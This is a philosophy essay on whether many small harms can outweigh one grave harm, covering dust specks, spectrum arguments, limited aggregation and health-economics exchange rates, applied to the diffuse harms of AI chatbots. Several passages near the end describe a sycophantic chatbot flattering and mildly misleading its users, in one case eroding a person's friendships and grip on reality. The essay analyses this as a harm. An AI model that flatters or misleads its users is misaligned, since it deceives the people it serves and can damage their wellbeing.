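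Yudkowsky (2008) thinks the specks are worse than the torture. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, he gives the most direct reason for adding harms together, which is that how bad a harm to one person is does not depend on what is happening to strangers on the other side of the universe. Two separate harms of the same kind are therefore exactly twice as bad as one. If each speck adds a fixed amount of badness ε, however small, and the torture has a finite badness T, the specks are worse once their number exceeds T/ε.

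One objection to this conclusion is that each further speck matters less than the one before. If the first has a badness of 1, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, even infinitely many add up to only 2. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) replies in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* that one person's irritated eye would then matter less because of other irritated eyes in distant galaxies, which is hard to believe. Another objection is that torture is infinitely worse than a speck, but this implies that somewhere between mild pain and agony, a tiny increase in intensity takes the badness from finite to infinite.

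Both writers also distrust the intuition that the torture is worse, because people respond poorly to large numbers. Yudkowsky cites research in which people would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. If a million specks and a trillion specks feel much the same, the feeling that no number of specks could be worse than the torture is weak evidence that none could. This is a fair point, but it also casts doubt on some of the intuitions in favour of adding up small harms, since those also involve crowds that nobody can imagine.

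### The spectrum argument

A dust speck and 50 years of torture are so different that people may doubt whether they belong on one scale. The spectrum argument goes from the torture to the speck through a long series of harms, each slightly milder than the last, instead of comparing the two directly.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a version of the argument with two premises. The first, replacement, is that making a harm very slightly milder but inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse. The second, transitivity, is that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. Suppose one person is boiled in water at 200 degrees. It would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees. The series continues until an enormous crowd is sitting in water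 that is only mildly uncomfortable. If every step makes things worse, then by transitivity the crowd's discomfort is worse than the one person's agony.

In *Still Lives for Headaches*, Schönherr (2017) builds a similar series that starts with an early death, moves through migraines seven days a week, then six, and so on, and ends with a barely noticeable one-minute headache. In this series, it is worse for ten people to have migraines six days a week than for one person to have them every day, and worse still for 100 people to have them five days a week.

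The steps must be large enough for the series to reach lukewarm water. If each step halved the distance between the water's temperature and 100 degrees, giving 150, 125, 112.5 and so on, every step could make things worse, yet the series would never get there. Schönherr reports that John Broome pointed out this problem in an earlier version of the argument, and *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses a similar charge by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve. A finite series with steps of a fixed size avoids the problem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

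### Is there a threshold between kinds of harm?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey rejects Replacement. He argues that a harm that interferes with a person's life projects, such as becoming a philosopher or a musician, is worse than any number of harms that don't. Death ends all of a person's projects, whereas a mild headache doesn't interfere with them, so no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death.

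This sounds reasonable for harms at opposite ends of the series, but Dorsey's view also applies to adjacent harms. Schönherr imagines Bob, whose ambition is to play the trombone. Ann must either give Bob headaches that make the trombone unbearable, so he switches to the flute, his second choice, or give everyone on Earth headaches slightly too mild to interfere with their plans. Dorsey's threshold implies that Ann should give everyone the milder headaches, which seems absurd.

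Dorsey could reply that only the loss of every possible project counts. Schönherr then changes the case so that Bob's migraines would stop him from pursuing any project, while the alternative would make everybody on Earth give up almost all of theirs. Choosing the alternative still seems wrong. These examples are strong evidence against Dorsey's threshold. They don't prove that no threshold exists, but any other proposed threshold would have to be tested in the same way at its boundary.

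A commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post looks for the boundary in the nervous system. Dust specks and torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits, and no number of specks produces agony, just as no number of raindrops at 20°C produces the heat of a plasma bolt. That is true, but it is compatible with full aggregation, whose defenders claim that a world without agony can be worse than one with it. The physiological differences also don't establish how much each kind of pain matters.

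Bentham's Bulldog adds that a threshold of intensity is unstable once duration can vary. The argument starts with a ten-minute pain just above the supposed threshold. Each step shortens the pain by a second and inflicts it on 100,000 times as many people, until a huge number of people each feel it for only one second. The last step replaces each one-second pain with ten minutes of pain just below the threshold. If every step makes things worse, the milder pains together outweigh the original stronger one. To keep the threshold, its defender must say either that shortening a pain by a second at some point matters more than multiplying its victims by 100,000, or that a barely perceptible drop in intensity matters more than making the pain last 600 times as long.

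Voorhoeve gives a different argument against adding up small harms to outweigh a much larger one. He holds that a person's claim counts against a much stronger one only if that person could permissibly put her own claim first. Nobody may let a stranger die to cure her own headache, so a third party choosing between the stranger's life and ten million headaches should ignore the headaches. This is a form of limited aggregation, on which harms to different people may be added only if each is serious enough relative to the competing harm.

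Schönherr objects that what people may do for themselves is a poor guide to what a third party should do. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but he can see that an outsider should save the stranger. Schönherr adds that even if one headache can't outweigh a life, it might deserve a very small weight, like a small chance in an extremely biased lottery. Voorhoeve would have to show that its weight is zero, but Schönherr thinks he only assumes it.

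### Could the boundary be vague?

One problem with a threshold is that a sharp line between neighbouring pains looks arbitrary, but many ordinary words have no sharp line either. A person 2.5 metres in height is tall, and taking away one millimetre never seems to change that. Yet after a thousand such steps the person is 1.5 metres in height and not tall. Philosophers call this a sorites argument. It goes wrong somewhere because "tall" is vague, although nobody can point to the faulty step.

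The spectrum argument may go wrong in the same way as a sorites argument, though Derek Parfit, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin all denied this. Each step in a sorites argument seems to make no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum argument seems to make things definitely better or worse.

In *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) answers them with a series of pleasures. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. He starts with an ecstatic pleasure and repeatedly makes it slightly weaker but twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, because such a small drop in intensity couldn't turn ecstasy into something else. It would follow that a very long, barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic one, which is plainly false because the long pleasure is never ecstatic.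 Every step is a claim that two pleasures differ, as Parfit and the others required, yet the argument clearly fails because "ecstatic" is vague.

To see how this might work for pains, suppose 1,000 steps separate torture from a speck, and the line between grave and trivial pain could equally well be drawn at any of them. Each step makes things worse under 999 of the 1,000 possible lines, which would explain why each one looks right. But wherever the line is drawn, the step that crosses it fails, so the conclusion fails too.

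Thomas shows that vagueness can undermine spectrum arguments but leaves open how many. Hájek and Rabinowicz offer a related account in which some steps are only "almost better", a relation that can form a cycle. On either account, someone who thinks that no number of specks is as bad as torture can explain why every step seemed convincing. But wherever we draw the line, a single pain just above it outweighs any number of pains just below it, and that is no easier to accept when the line's location is uncertain.

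Appealing to vagueness doesn't save Dorsey's view either. As Schönherr points out, a million people could have serious migraines for a month with their life plans clearly intact, and this would still be worse than Bob's switch to the flute.

### Doubts about transitivity

Rachels and Temkin drew a more radical conclusion, that "worse than" and "better than" might not be transitive. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two choices he has put to thousands of people. The first is between a certain pain and a slightly weaker one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is between two very long lives of equal length, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, and the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95 per cent of people prefer the shorter pain in the first choice and, however long the life, the extra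 mosquito bite in the second. Repeating the first choice many times, with ever weaker and longer pains, leads from the torture to the mosquito bite, so these people's answers can't all be right if "better than" is transitive.

In this version, all the pain falls on one person, so Temkin's audiences can't be refusing to add up the pains merely because they belong to different people. They seem to think that mosquito bites are too minor to add up to something like torture, even within a single life.

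Temkin explains that transitivity could fail because the considerations that matter may depend on which outcomes we are comparing. If each outcome instead had its own degree of goodness, fixed by what it contains, "better than" would have to be transitive, as "larger than" is for numbers. Multiplying intensity by duration seems right when we compare two similar pains, but most people stop multiplying when one pain would wreck a life and the other would hardly affect it. A could then be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

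There are strong replies to the view that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with these preferences who starts with B would pay a penny to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B, and would end up with what she had at the start but three cents poorer. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that such a cycle breaks a simple rule for combining unrelated things. A and B together should be better than B and C together, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But both pairs contain B, and C is better than A, so the second pair should be better.

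Giving up transitivity might not remove the strangeness. Bentham's Bulldog cites Theron Pummer, who compares each level of pain directly with the torture instead of with the next level. On this view, enough pains nearly as intense as the torture can outweigh it, but no number of specks can. So at some level, enough pains outweigh the torture, although no number of very slightly milder pains would.

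Temkin once thought that these cases showed transitivity to be false. He now regards them as impossibility arguments, which show that several attractive claims can't all be true, and he can't decide which one to reject. Full aggregation rejects the claim that no number of trivial harms is as bad as torture. This seems the least damaging choice in theory, because the alternatives conflict with principles that people rely on everywhere, including when they compare cars two at a time before buying one. But many people are more confident in the claim about torture than in any of the principles, and the spectrum argument gives them no independent reason to abandon it.

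### Parfit's harmless torturers

Another reason to take tiny harms seriously comes from a thought experiment in Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, who begins the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on a machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but is in severe pain by the end. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

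It would be ridiculous for the torturers to claim that they had stopped doing wrong. Parfit thought a pain might become worse without the sufferer being able to tell, in which case each torturer does a very small harm to each of a thousand people. But he preferred an explanation that did not depend on this. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

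Critics have questioned both explanations. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that imperceptible contributions can't add up to a perceptible harm. If we asked a victim how he felt after every turn of the switch, his answer would have to change at some point, and that turn would have made a noticeable difference. No torturer knows whether his turn will be decisive, so each runs a small risk of doing real harm, and the expected harm explains why his act is wrong. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that there need not be a decisive turn, because the boundary between one level of pain and the next may be vague. She also objected to Parfit's appeal to sets of acts, because telling a torturer that the group does harm doesn't explain why he should stay at home if that would help no one.

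Parfit's case offers less support for full aggregation than it might seem to, because everyone agrees that the victims are in agony and the dispute is only about how to assign responsibility for it. In both of his arrangements, the torturers turn a switch a million times, and every victim receives a thousand of those turns. The dust specks are like a third arrangement, in which the torturers give one turn each to a million different people and nobody is in severe pain.

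If a chatbot gives one person hundreds of slightly misleading replies over a year, and she gradually loses her friends or her grip on reality, she has suffered a grave harm. It would be a mistake to ignore that harm because each reply was trivial. Parfit's argument applies directly to her, but not to a billion people who each read one misleading reply and lose a few seconds. To count their losses as equal to a death, we need the spectrum argument or Yudkowsky's argument about separate harms.

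### How much would each user have to lose?

Even if full aggregation is true, it only implies that some number of small harms would outweigh a great one. That number may be far larger than the number of people who exist. In the boiling water series, suppose that the temperatures are in Fahrenheit and the last bath is at 110 degrees, which is uncomfortably hot. There are 9,000 steps, each with 100 times as many people as the one before, so the last bath contains 10^18,000 people. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. With a billion people, we would run out before the fifth step, when the water was still close to 200 degrees.

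The whole series would fit within a population of a billion if each step added only 0.23 per cent more people. But it is far from obvious that adding so few people while cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree makes things worse. The spectrum argument is convincing because the crowds grow so fast, but that growth also prevents us from using it to work out what a billion small harms add up to.

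For that, we need an exchange rate. The simplest assumption is that a second of healthy life has the same value whoever loses it. With a billion users and 40 years lost per death, these losses would then be equal:

| Number of deaths | Equivalent loss for each of a billion users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 21 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 days |
| 100,000,000 | 4 years |

A system that took a second or two of healthy life from each user would do as much harm as one that killed a single person. To do as much harm as a catastrophe with a million deaths, it would have to take about 15 days from each user, which is not a trivial loss. So someone who accepts full aggregation can consistently regard a chatbot's diffuse harms as serious and still think they are far less harmful than a catastrophe.

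### Exchange rates in health economics

To use these figures for a chatbot, somebody has to convert annoyance, bad advice or loneliness into lost time. Health economists do this for illness. They give each condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as being dead, and multiply it by the time people spend in that condition. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the harm done by hundreds of illnesses and injuries, used these weights in its 2013 edition:

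- mild loss of distance vision: 0.003
- tension headache: 0.037
- migraine: 0.441
- acute schizophrenia: 0.778

At these rates, about nine and a half million hours of tension headache equal one death. A billion users would reach that total if each had a headache for 34 seconds. They would match a million deaths if each had a continuous headache for 13 months.

The study based its weights on surveys of the public. For the 2010 edition, about 30,000 people compared pairs of short descriptions and chose the healthier of the two people described. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions were probably about equally bad, and if nearly everyone agreed, they were far apart. These comparisons space the conditions along a scale but don't connect the scale to death, so some respondents also chose between a programme that would save 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness and another that would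 prevent a larger number of non-fatal cases. A respondent who believes that no number of headaches equals a death can't express that view as a disability weight, because the method assumes that enough small harms always equal a death and uses the answers only to estimate how many.

The rates can also change greatly when the harms themselves have not. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 in the 2010 edition to 0.215 in the 2013 edition, after the researchers reworded the descriptions.

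No one has established such a weight for the loss of social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured among users of a sycophantic chatbot, and the total depends almost entirely on that weight. Suppose that 160 million people each lost 0.19 points on the seven-point scale for three weeks. If the full range of the scale were worth as much as the difference between death and full health, which is surely too generous, the loss would equal about 7,300 deaths. If the range were worth a hundredth as much, the loss would equal about 73 deaths.

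### Oregon's ranking of treatments

Oregon tried to use rates of this kind to decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state wanted to extend Medicaid to more residents and planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. In 1990 a state commission ranked more than 1,600 illness-treatment pairs by cost-effectiveness. It estimated how much each treatment improved a patient's quality of life, multiplied this by the number of years the benefit would last, and divided the treatment's cost by the result.

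The ranking put capping a tooth just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman if untreated. According to figures the physician David Hadorn published in 1991, a capped tooth improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years and cost $38.10. The surgery improved it by 0.71 for 48 years and cost $4,015. Each treatment therefore cost a little under $120 per year of full health. The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and the formula counted the benefit of those caps as about equal to that of the operation.

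Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some of the cost and duration estimates were crude. Hadorn thought the deeper problem was a clash with what ethicists call the rule of rescue, people's strong sense of duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. The health economist Erik Nord blamed the measurement of quality of life. The commission had used a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated states of health from 0, as bad as death, to 100. If someone rates life with a bad tooth at 92, the formula implies that curing 13 people's toothache is better than saving one person's life for the same length of time, although the person who gave the rating has not agreed to that. Peter Ubel and colleagues later asked the same people both to rate states of health and to choose between patients, and found that their choices gave far more weight to saving lives than their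 ratings implied.

Oregon's list is therefore weaker evidence against full aggregation than it looks. A believer in full aggregation can say that the commission had the wrong rate, and that the right number of capped teeth was perhaps 10,000 or a million instead of 105. The commission dropped the list rather than look for a better number. For its new list in 1991, it first sorted treatments into broad categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health at the top. Cheap treatments for minor complaints could no longer rank above the surgery, however many teeth the state could cap for the same money.

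## The argument that some harms are too small to add up

Some philosophers think Oregon could never have found the right exchange rate between capped teeth and lives, because none exists. They hold that when one person's life is at stake, a trivial harm to somebody else counts for nothing, however many people suffer it. The most radical argument for ignoring how many people are harmed rejects adding altogether, even when every harm is a death.

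### Nobody feels the total

Suppose a rescuer has a small supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. As Lawlor (2006) recalls in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Taurek (1977) denied in *Should the numbers count?* that the rescuer has to. Taurek would toss a coin, which the philosopher Otsuka notes gives each person an equal chance.

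Taurek's reason is that nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the five would lose one life, and David would lose just as much. Taurek thought the same about pain. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he wrote, because however many people have a minor headache, none of them has a migraine.

That is true, and believers in full aggregation accept it. Yudkowsky never supposed that any one person would feel all the dust specks. The dispute is about whether an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, and Taurek needs the further premise that it can't. But if five deaths are no worse than one, as Taurek concludes, a million deaths are no worse than one either. Someone who uses his argument to dismiss a billion wasted minutes also gives up the ordinary reason for fearing a catastrophe more than a single death.

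Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. In Parfit's (1978) reconstruction in *Innumerate Ethics*, we can save either X's life or Y's arm. If the choice were Y's, he would be allowed to save his own arm. Taurek assumes that a bystander's duty can't differ from Y's, and concludes that we have no duty to save X's life either. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and Y could give us a duty that Y lacks. An obvious difference is that the arm is Y's own, which is also the basis of Schönherr's objection to Voorhoeve.

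### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon resists adding in a less extreme way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones works in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to finish, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

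On Scanlon's theory, we must be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects, and each may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and a viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of football. The viewer can't strengthen that complaint by citing the millions who share it, because their disappointment isn't hers. Jones therefore has the strongest complaint, so on this theory we should spare him the agony.

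But the same reasoning seems to stop the five's greater number from counting in their favor against David. Scanlon answered with a tie-break. If a rescuer can save either A or both B and C, the claims of A and B balance, and C could complain that tossing a coin treats C's presence as making no difference. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, doubts that this works. A lottery with better odds for the larger group would also let C's presence make a difference. And C's complaint would be no stronger in a group of a billion than in a group of two, although most people think the case for saving the larger group grows with its size.

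Scanlon's view has even more trouble with harms of different sizes. Most people would let one person die to save enough others from paraplegia. To allow this, Scanlon has to say that several cases of paraplegia can tie with a death, and then explain why several million headaches can't. He replied that a lesser harm counts only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. He didn't say what makes a harm relevant, and later admitted that the part of his book on this problem satisfied him least.

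### Adding only the claims that are close enough

Frances Kamm had already defended a similar idea, which she called the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. In her best-known case, a doctor can save either A or B from a fatal illness, and saving B would leave enough medicine to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide whom the doctor saves, because it would be wrong to take away A's equal chance of survival for something so minor.

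Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a procedure, and it is the standard statement of limited aggregation. It works like this:

1. Everyone whose well-being depends on the choice has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off he or she would be without it.
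4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right option satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Let sᵢ be the strength of person i's claim, M the strongest claim on the other side, and r the fraction of M that a claim must reach to be relevant. An option's score is the sum of sᵢ over the people it helps for whom sᵢ ≥ r × M. Full aggregation is the special case where r = 0.

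These numbers are only for illustration. A claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against losing a limb 25, and a claim against a mild headache 0.001. The value of r is one tenth. Each user loses the equivalent of 21 minutes of life to the chatbot's bad advice, which is a millionth of a death, so each user's claim has a strength of 0.0001.

| Choice | Total of the smaller harms | Are they relevant to a death? | Limited aggregation | Full aggregation |
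|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death or a million headaches | 1,000 | No, 0.001 is below 10 | Save the life | Prevent the headaches |
| One death or five lost limbs | 125 | Yes, 25 is above 10 | Save the limbs | Save the limbs |
| One death or slightly worse advice for a billion users | 100,000 | No, 0.0001 is below 10 | Save the life | Improve the advice |

A believer in full aggregation counts the bad advice in the last row as equal to a thousand deaths, while a believer in limited aggregation would give it zero weight even if there were a trillion users.

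Most defenders of limited aggregation make claims about what we ought to do, not about which outcome is worse. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, grants for the sake of argument that enough headaches are worse than a death, but looks for a way to deny that anyone may let a person die to prevent them. Someone with this view can accept the spectrum argument, which is about better and worse outcomes. So a proof that a billion small losses add up to more harm than a death wouldn't show that a developer should prevent the small losses first.

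### What people choose

Surveys suggest that full aggregation is unpopular. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports a survey by Korbinian Rueger of 532 people, mainly philosophers and philosophy students. About 64 per cent said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a young adult's life, but that preventing any number of day-long mild headaches could not. Another 31 per cent thought neither could, and only 4 per cent thought both could. People who already cared about the topic were probably more likely to answer.

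In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff asked ordinary Americans similar questions. In their first experiment, a hospital manager could open an operating room for ten patients with acute appendicitis, who would otherwise die, or one for a larger number of patients with a milder condition. Participants either gave the number at which the manager should switch or said no number was large enough. No number was large enough for 94 per cent of participants when the milder condition was a pea-sized lump on the hand that hurts slightly once a month, and for 68 per cent when it was a growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant, often severe headaches.

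Over six such comparisons, 58 per cent of participants gave a number in some cases but not others, 39 per cent never gave one, and 3 per cent always did. Only 77 people passed the researchers' checks, so these percentages are rough. They also don't show that the 58 per cent were following anything like Voorhoeve's procedure. More than half of all participants refused to trade the brain growth against a badly damaged knee at any number, although both are serious chronic conditions. Some people may dislike trading one patient against others and choose "no number" when a researcher offers it.

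Yudkowsky worries that nobody can imagine the crowds involved. *Intuitions about large number cases*, which uses the example of hangnails and two years of torture, replies that the judgement against adding up tiny pains has decent support that doesn't depend on imagining huge numbers. Even if that is right, a judgement's popularity is modest evidence in ethics, though it does matter for public policy. Health economists who weigh headaches against deaths on one scale use a method that nearly all of these participants would reject for some pairs of conditions.

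### Why would a headache count for nothing?

A defender of limited aggregation has to say which claims are too small to be relevant against a larger one, and why. Voorhoeve's test is whether a person could permissibly put her own claim first. We imagine ourselves in each person's position, with as much concern for ourselves as morality allows. A man about to become paraplegic may spend his own money on preventing that instead of on curing a dying stranger. We can sympathise with his wish to come first, so his claim is relevant. Someone with a headache should put the stranger's life first, even from his own point of view, so his claim is not relevant.

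Fingers are a harder case. By Voorhoeve's test, if a man may keep his finger instead of saving a stranger's life, then fingers are relevant to lives, and saving enough of them would justify letting someone die. In another experiment, Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 people about a hospital that could save either many severed fingers or one patient with a deadly head injury. About 66 per cent said that no number of fingers was enough to justify letting the patient die. Kneer and Viehoff then asked how much the participants themselves would have to sacrifice to rescue someone from a burning building. Of those who had refused to trade the life for fingers, about 41 per cent thought they didn't have to give up even one finger. The test implies that these people should have accepted that enough fingers could outweigh a life.

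As Kneer and Viehoff point out, this doesn't refute Voorhoeve, whose claim is about what morality permits, not what people believe. But much of the appeal of limited aggregation comes from its fit with ordinary judgements, and here two sets of those judgements aren't related in the way his explanation would lead us to expect.

Zhang has a more direct objection. Suppose a woman has solemnly promised to save B's life if it is ever in danger, even if she loses both arms doing so. Because of the promise, she may not put her arms ahead of his life, so Voorhoeve's test would give them no weight. Yet a third party who must choose between her arms and B's life should surely still give her arms some weight.

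Zhang argues instead that a trivial interest stops being a reason at all. Suppose a stamp collector could afford a rare stamp if his uncle died early and left him some money. Most people would say the stamp gives him no reason to hide his uncle's asthma medicine, not even a weak one. Zhang also compares a struggling parent who sells a Rembrandt to a buyer known to want it destroyed with someone who folds one up to steady a wobbly table. The parent may have misjudged how valuable the painting is, while the other person doesn't understand what kind of value it has. For Zhang, letting a person die to prevent any number of headaches is the second kind of mistake.

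This helps answer Schönherr's complaint that Voorhoeve merely assumed a weight of zero. Zhang also explains why numbers should count when the harms are serious, without adding up people's complaints. If a rescuer saves A and lets B and C die, she treats A's life as important enough to justify two deaths. B can object on his own behalf that his life matters just as much, and that saving him would have meant letting only one person die. The same argument works in proportion for paraplegia, but not for headaches, because an interest that provides no reason isn't owed equal consideration.

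Zhang's distinction is an attractive account of what it means for a harm to count for nothing, but it doesn't show where the boundary lies. Stamps and wobbly tables are easy cases. It is much less clear whether it would be improper to weigh a lost finger or a year of mild loneliness against a life.

### Verdicts that flip

Even with an agreed boundary, limited aggregation can produce strange results. Alastair Norcross imagines a choice between saving one life, saving 1,000 people from losing both arms, and saving a million people from a broken leg. Suppose losing both arms is relevant to death, and a broken leg is relevant to losing both arms but not to death. If you compare the options in pairs, you should save the 1,000 over the one, the million over the 1,000, and the one over the million. If you set off to save the life and a falling tree then blocks the way to the million, you must turn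 back and save the 1,000, even though you weren't going to help the million.

Kelleher thinks we can accept this. Imagine three Scrabble players, Anne, Bill and Clara. Anne always beats Bill, Bill always beats Clara, and Clara always beats Anne. With all three in the final, a bet on Anne is as sensible as any other. If Bill is disqualified, betting on Anne becomes foolish, because Clara always beats her. Removing an option you weren't going to choose can therefore change which choice is right.

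Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found cases that are harder to excuse. He supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh a death and ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, but that mild impairments are too minor to count against a death. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The 100 outweigh the ten, so the crew heads for the first group. It then learns that someone in the first group is also dying. If we test every claim against the strongest one in the whole situation, the mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn back and save the second group because the first includes someone in even greater need.

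Suppose we instead test each claim only against those on the other side, and that ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side, and a billion such people to the other. The one mild impairment counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. That one extra claim can tip the decision towards the dying person, against ten severe impairments and a billion mild ones.

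Victor Tadros and others have tried to repair the view by matching claims in stages. The death and the severe impairments cancel as far as they can, and the mild impairments are then weighed against each other, so the claims of the billion count. But this also lets C's sore throat decide between A's life and B's, which Kamm wanted to avoid. Kneer and Viehoff tested a case of this kind, in which a rescuer has one dose of antidote for two snakebite victims. When saving one of them would also let the rescuer cure her husband's half-hour headache, 55 per cent of participants would still toss a coin. When it would instead spare him a mild headache every week for life, only 22 per cent would toss a coin.

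Joe Horton has argued that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with a hospital. Suppose four lost limbs balance a death, four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, and lost fingers aren't relevant to death. If the hospital's manager can prevent either one death or five lost limbs, she should save the limbs. If she can prevent either 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers, she should save the fingers. Now suppose the hospital merges its wards, so she must choose between helping the dying patient and the 100 facing paraplegia, or helping the five losing limbs and the 1,000 losing fingers. Her two earlier decisions favour the limbs and fingers. But if she pairs the patients differently, the death outweighs the fingers and the paraplegias outweigh the limbs, so she should help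 the dying patient and the 100 facing paraplegia.

Hart concedes that some versions of limited aggregation fail here, because they let a group lose after it has gained more and stronger claims than its rival. He would help the dying patient and those facing paraplegia, and he accepts that two decisions can each be right while their combination is wrong, just as a football team can be weaker in every position and still win because its players work well together. His position is coherent, since anyone who believes in relevance already thinks that claims affect one another. But it means the right decision can depend on whether a manager decides about two wards separately or together, and an organisation often has some choice about that.

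### Three islands in the fog

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) shows that the view can also recommend something worse for everyone. A ship carries medicine needed on three islands. Without it, the one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Losing an arm is relevant to losing a life, and losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm, but losing a finger isn't relevant to losing a life. Because of fog, the captain knows only that the ship is in one of three equally likely positions. From each, she can reach a nearer island at once or a farther one after a stressful delay, but not both.

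| Nearer island | Farther island | Which should she save? |
|---|---|---|
| A, one life | B, 1,000 arms | B, because enough arms outweigh a life |
| B, 1,000 arms | C, a million fingers | C, because enough fingers outweigh the arms |
| C, a million fingers | A, one life | A, because fingers don't count against a life |

Wherever the ship is, limited aggregation favours the farther island, so the captain seems to have a conclusive reason to go there without waiting for the fog to clear. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever policy the captain follows, and if she always goes to the farther island, the rescue always comes late. The islanders would all vote for her to go to the nearer island.

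A believer in full aggregation does not face this puzzle, because he would save the million fingers in the last row too. A defender of limited aggregation must either judge the decision by each islander's prospects and go to the nearer island, knowing she would regret it as soon as the fog cleared, or judge it by the harms that will actually occur and do what every islander would vote against. Kowalczyk leaves that choice open, and it becomes pressing when the harm is itself a small risk of death.

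### What counts as one person's loss?

Limited aggregation gives a simple answer to part of the original question about AI. On this view, if a chatbot causes each user a trivial loss, as in pattern A, and preventing those losses would mean failing to prevent a catastrophe, then the losses have no weight, whether the system has a million users or eight billion.

Limited aggregation sets small harms aside only when they compete with much larger ones. Its defenders think headaches matter when no one's life depends on ignoring them. If a company can reduce flattery without taking staff or money from work on catastrophic risks, its users' small losses count in full. Voorhoeve also restricts his argument to cases where public bodies relieve naturally arising harms and the results are certain. A company that releases a faulty product causes the harm itself, and its users might have a stronger complaint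 than patients have against a health service that can't afford to treat them.

The loss must also be trivial for every user, not just on average. Voorhoeve gives the example of a cold, which occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection. In a large enough population, leaving colds untreated will gravely harm some people, and their claims count. If a flattering chatbot mildly misleads nearly all its users but ruins the life of one in a million, then a thousand out of a billion users have claims that pass the relevance test.

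The argument also depends on the period over which we measure each person's loss. Suppose a chatbot wastes one minute in each conversation, and a user has ten conversations a day for 40 years.

| Unit | Loss to one user |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 minute |
| One day | 10 minutes |
| One year | 61 hours |
| Forty years | 101 days |

Counting the harm by conversation or by person gives the same total under full aggregation, but under limited aggregation the choice can decide whether the harm counts as nothing or as a catastrophe. Nobody may let a stranger die to save a minute, so if we consider each conversation separately, the losses are irrelevant and their total is zero. If we instead add up each person's losses, they come to 101 days of her life, and it is much less obvious that she must give up that much for a stranger. If she needn't, her claim passes Voorhoeve's test, and a billion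 such claims come to about 278 million years, or nearly seven million deaths at 40 years lost per death.

Parfit used a similar problem to argue against ignoring small benefits. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, discusses his example, a principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose a million people face this choice a million times, with a different person standing to gain the year each time. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years. Following the principle every time therefore leaves each person with almost 11 months less life than choosing the minutes would.

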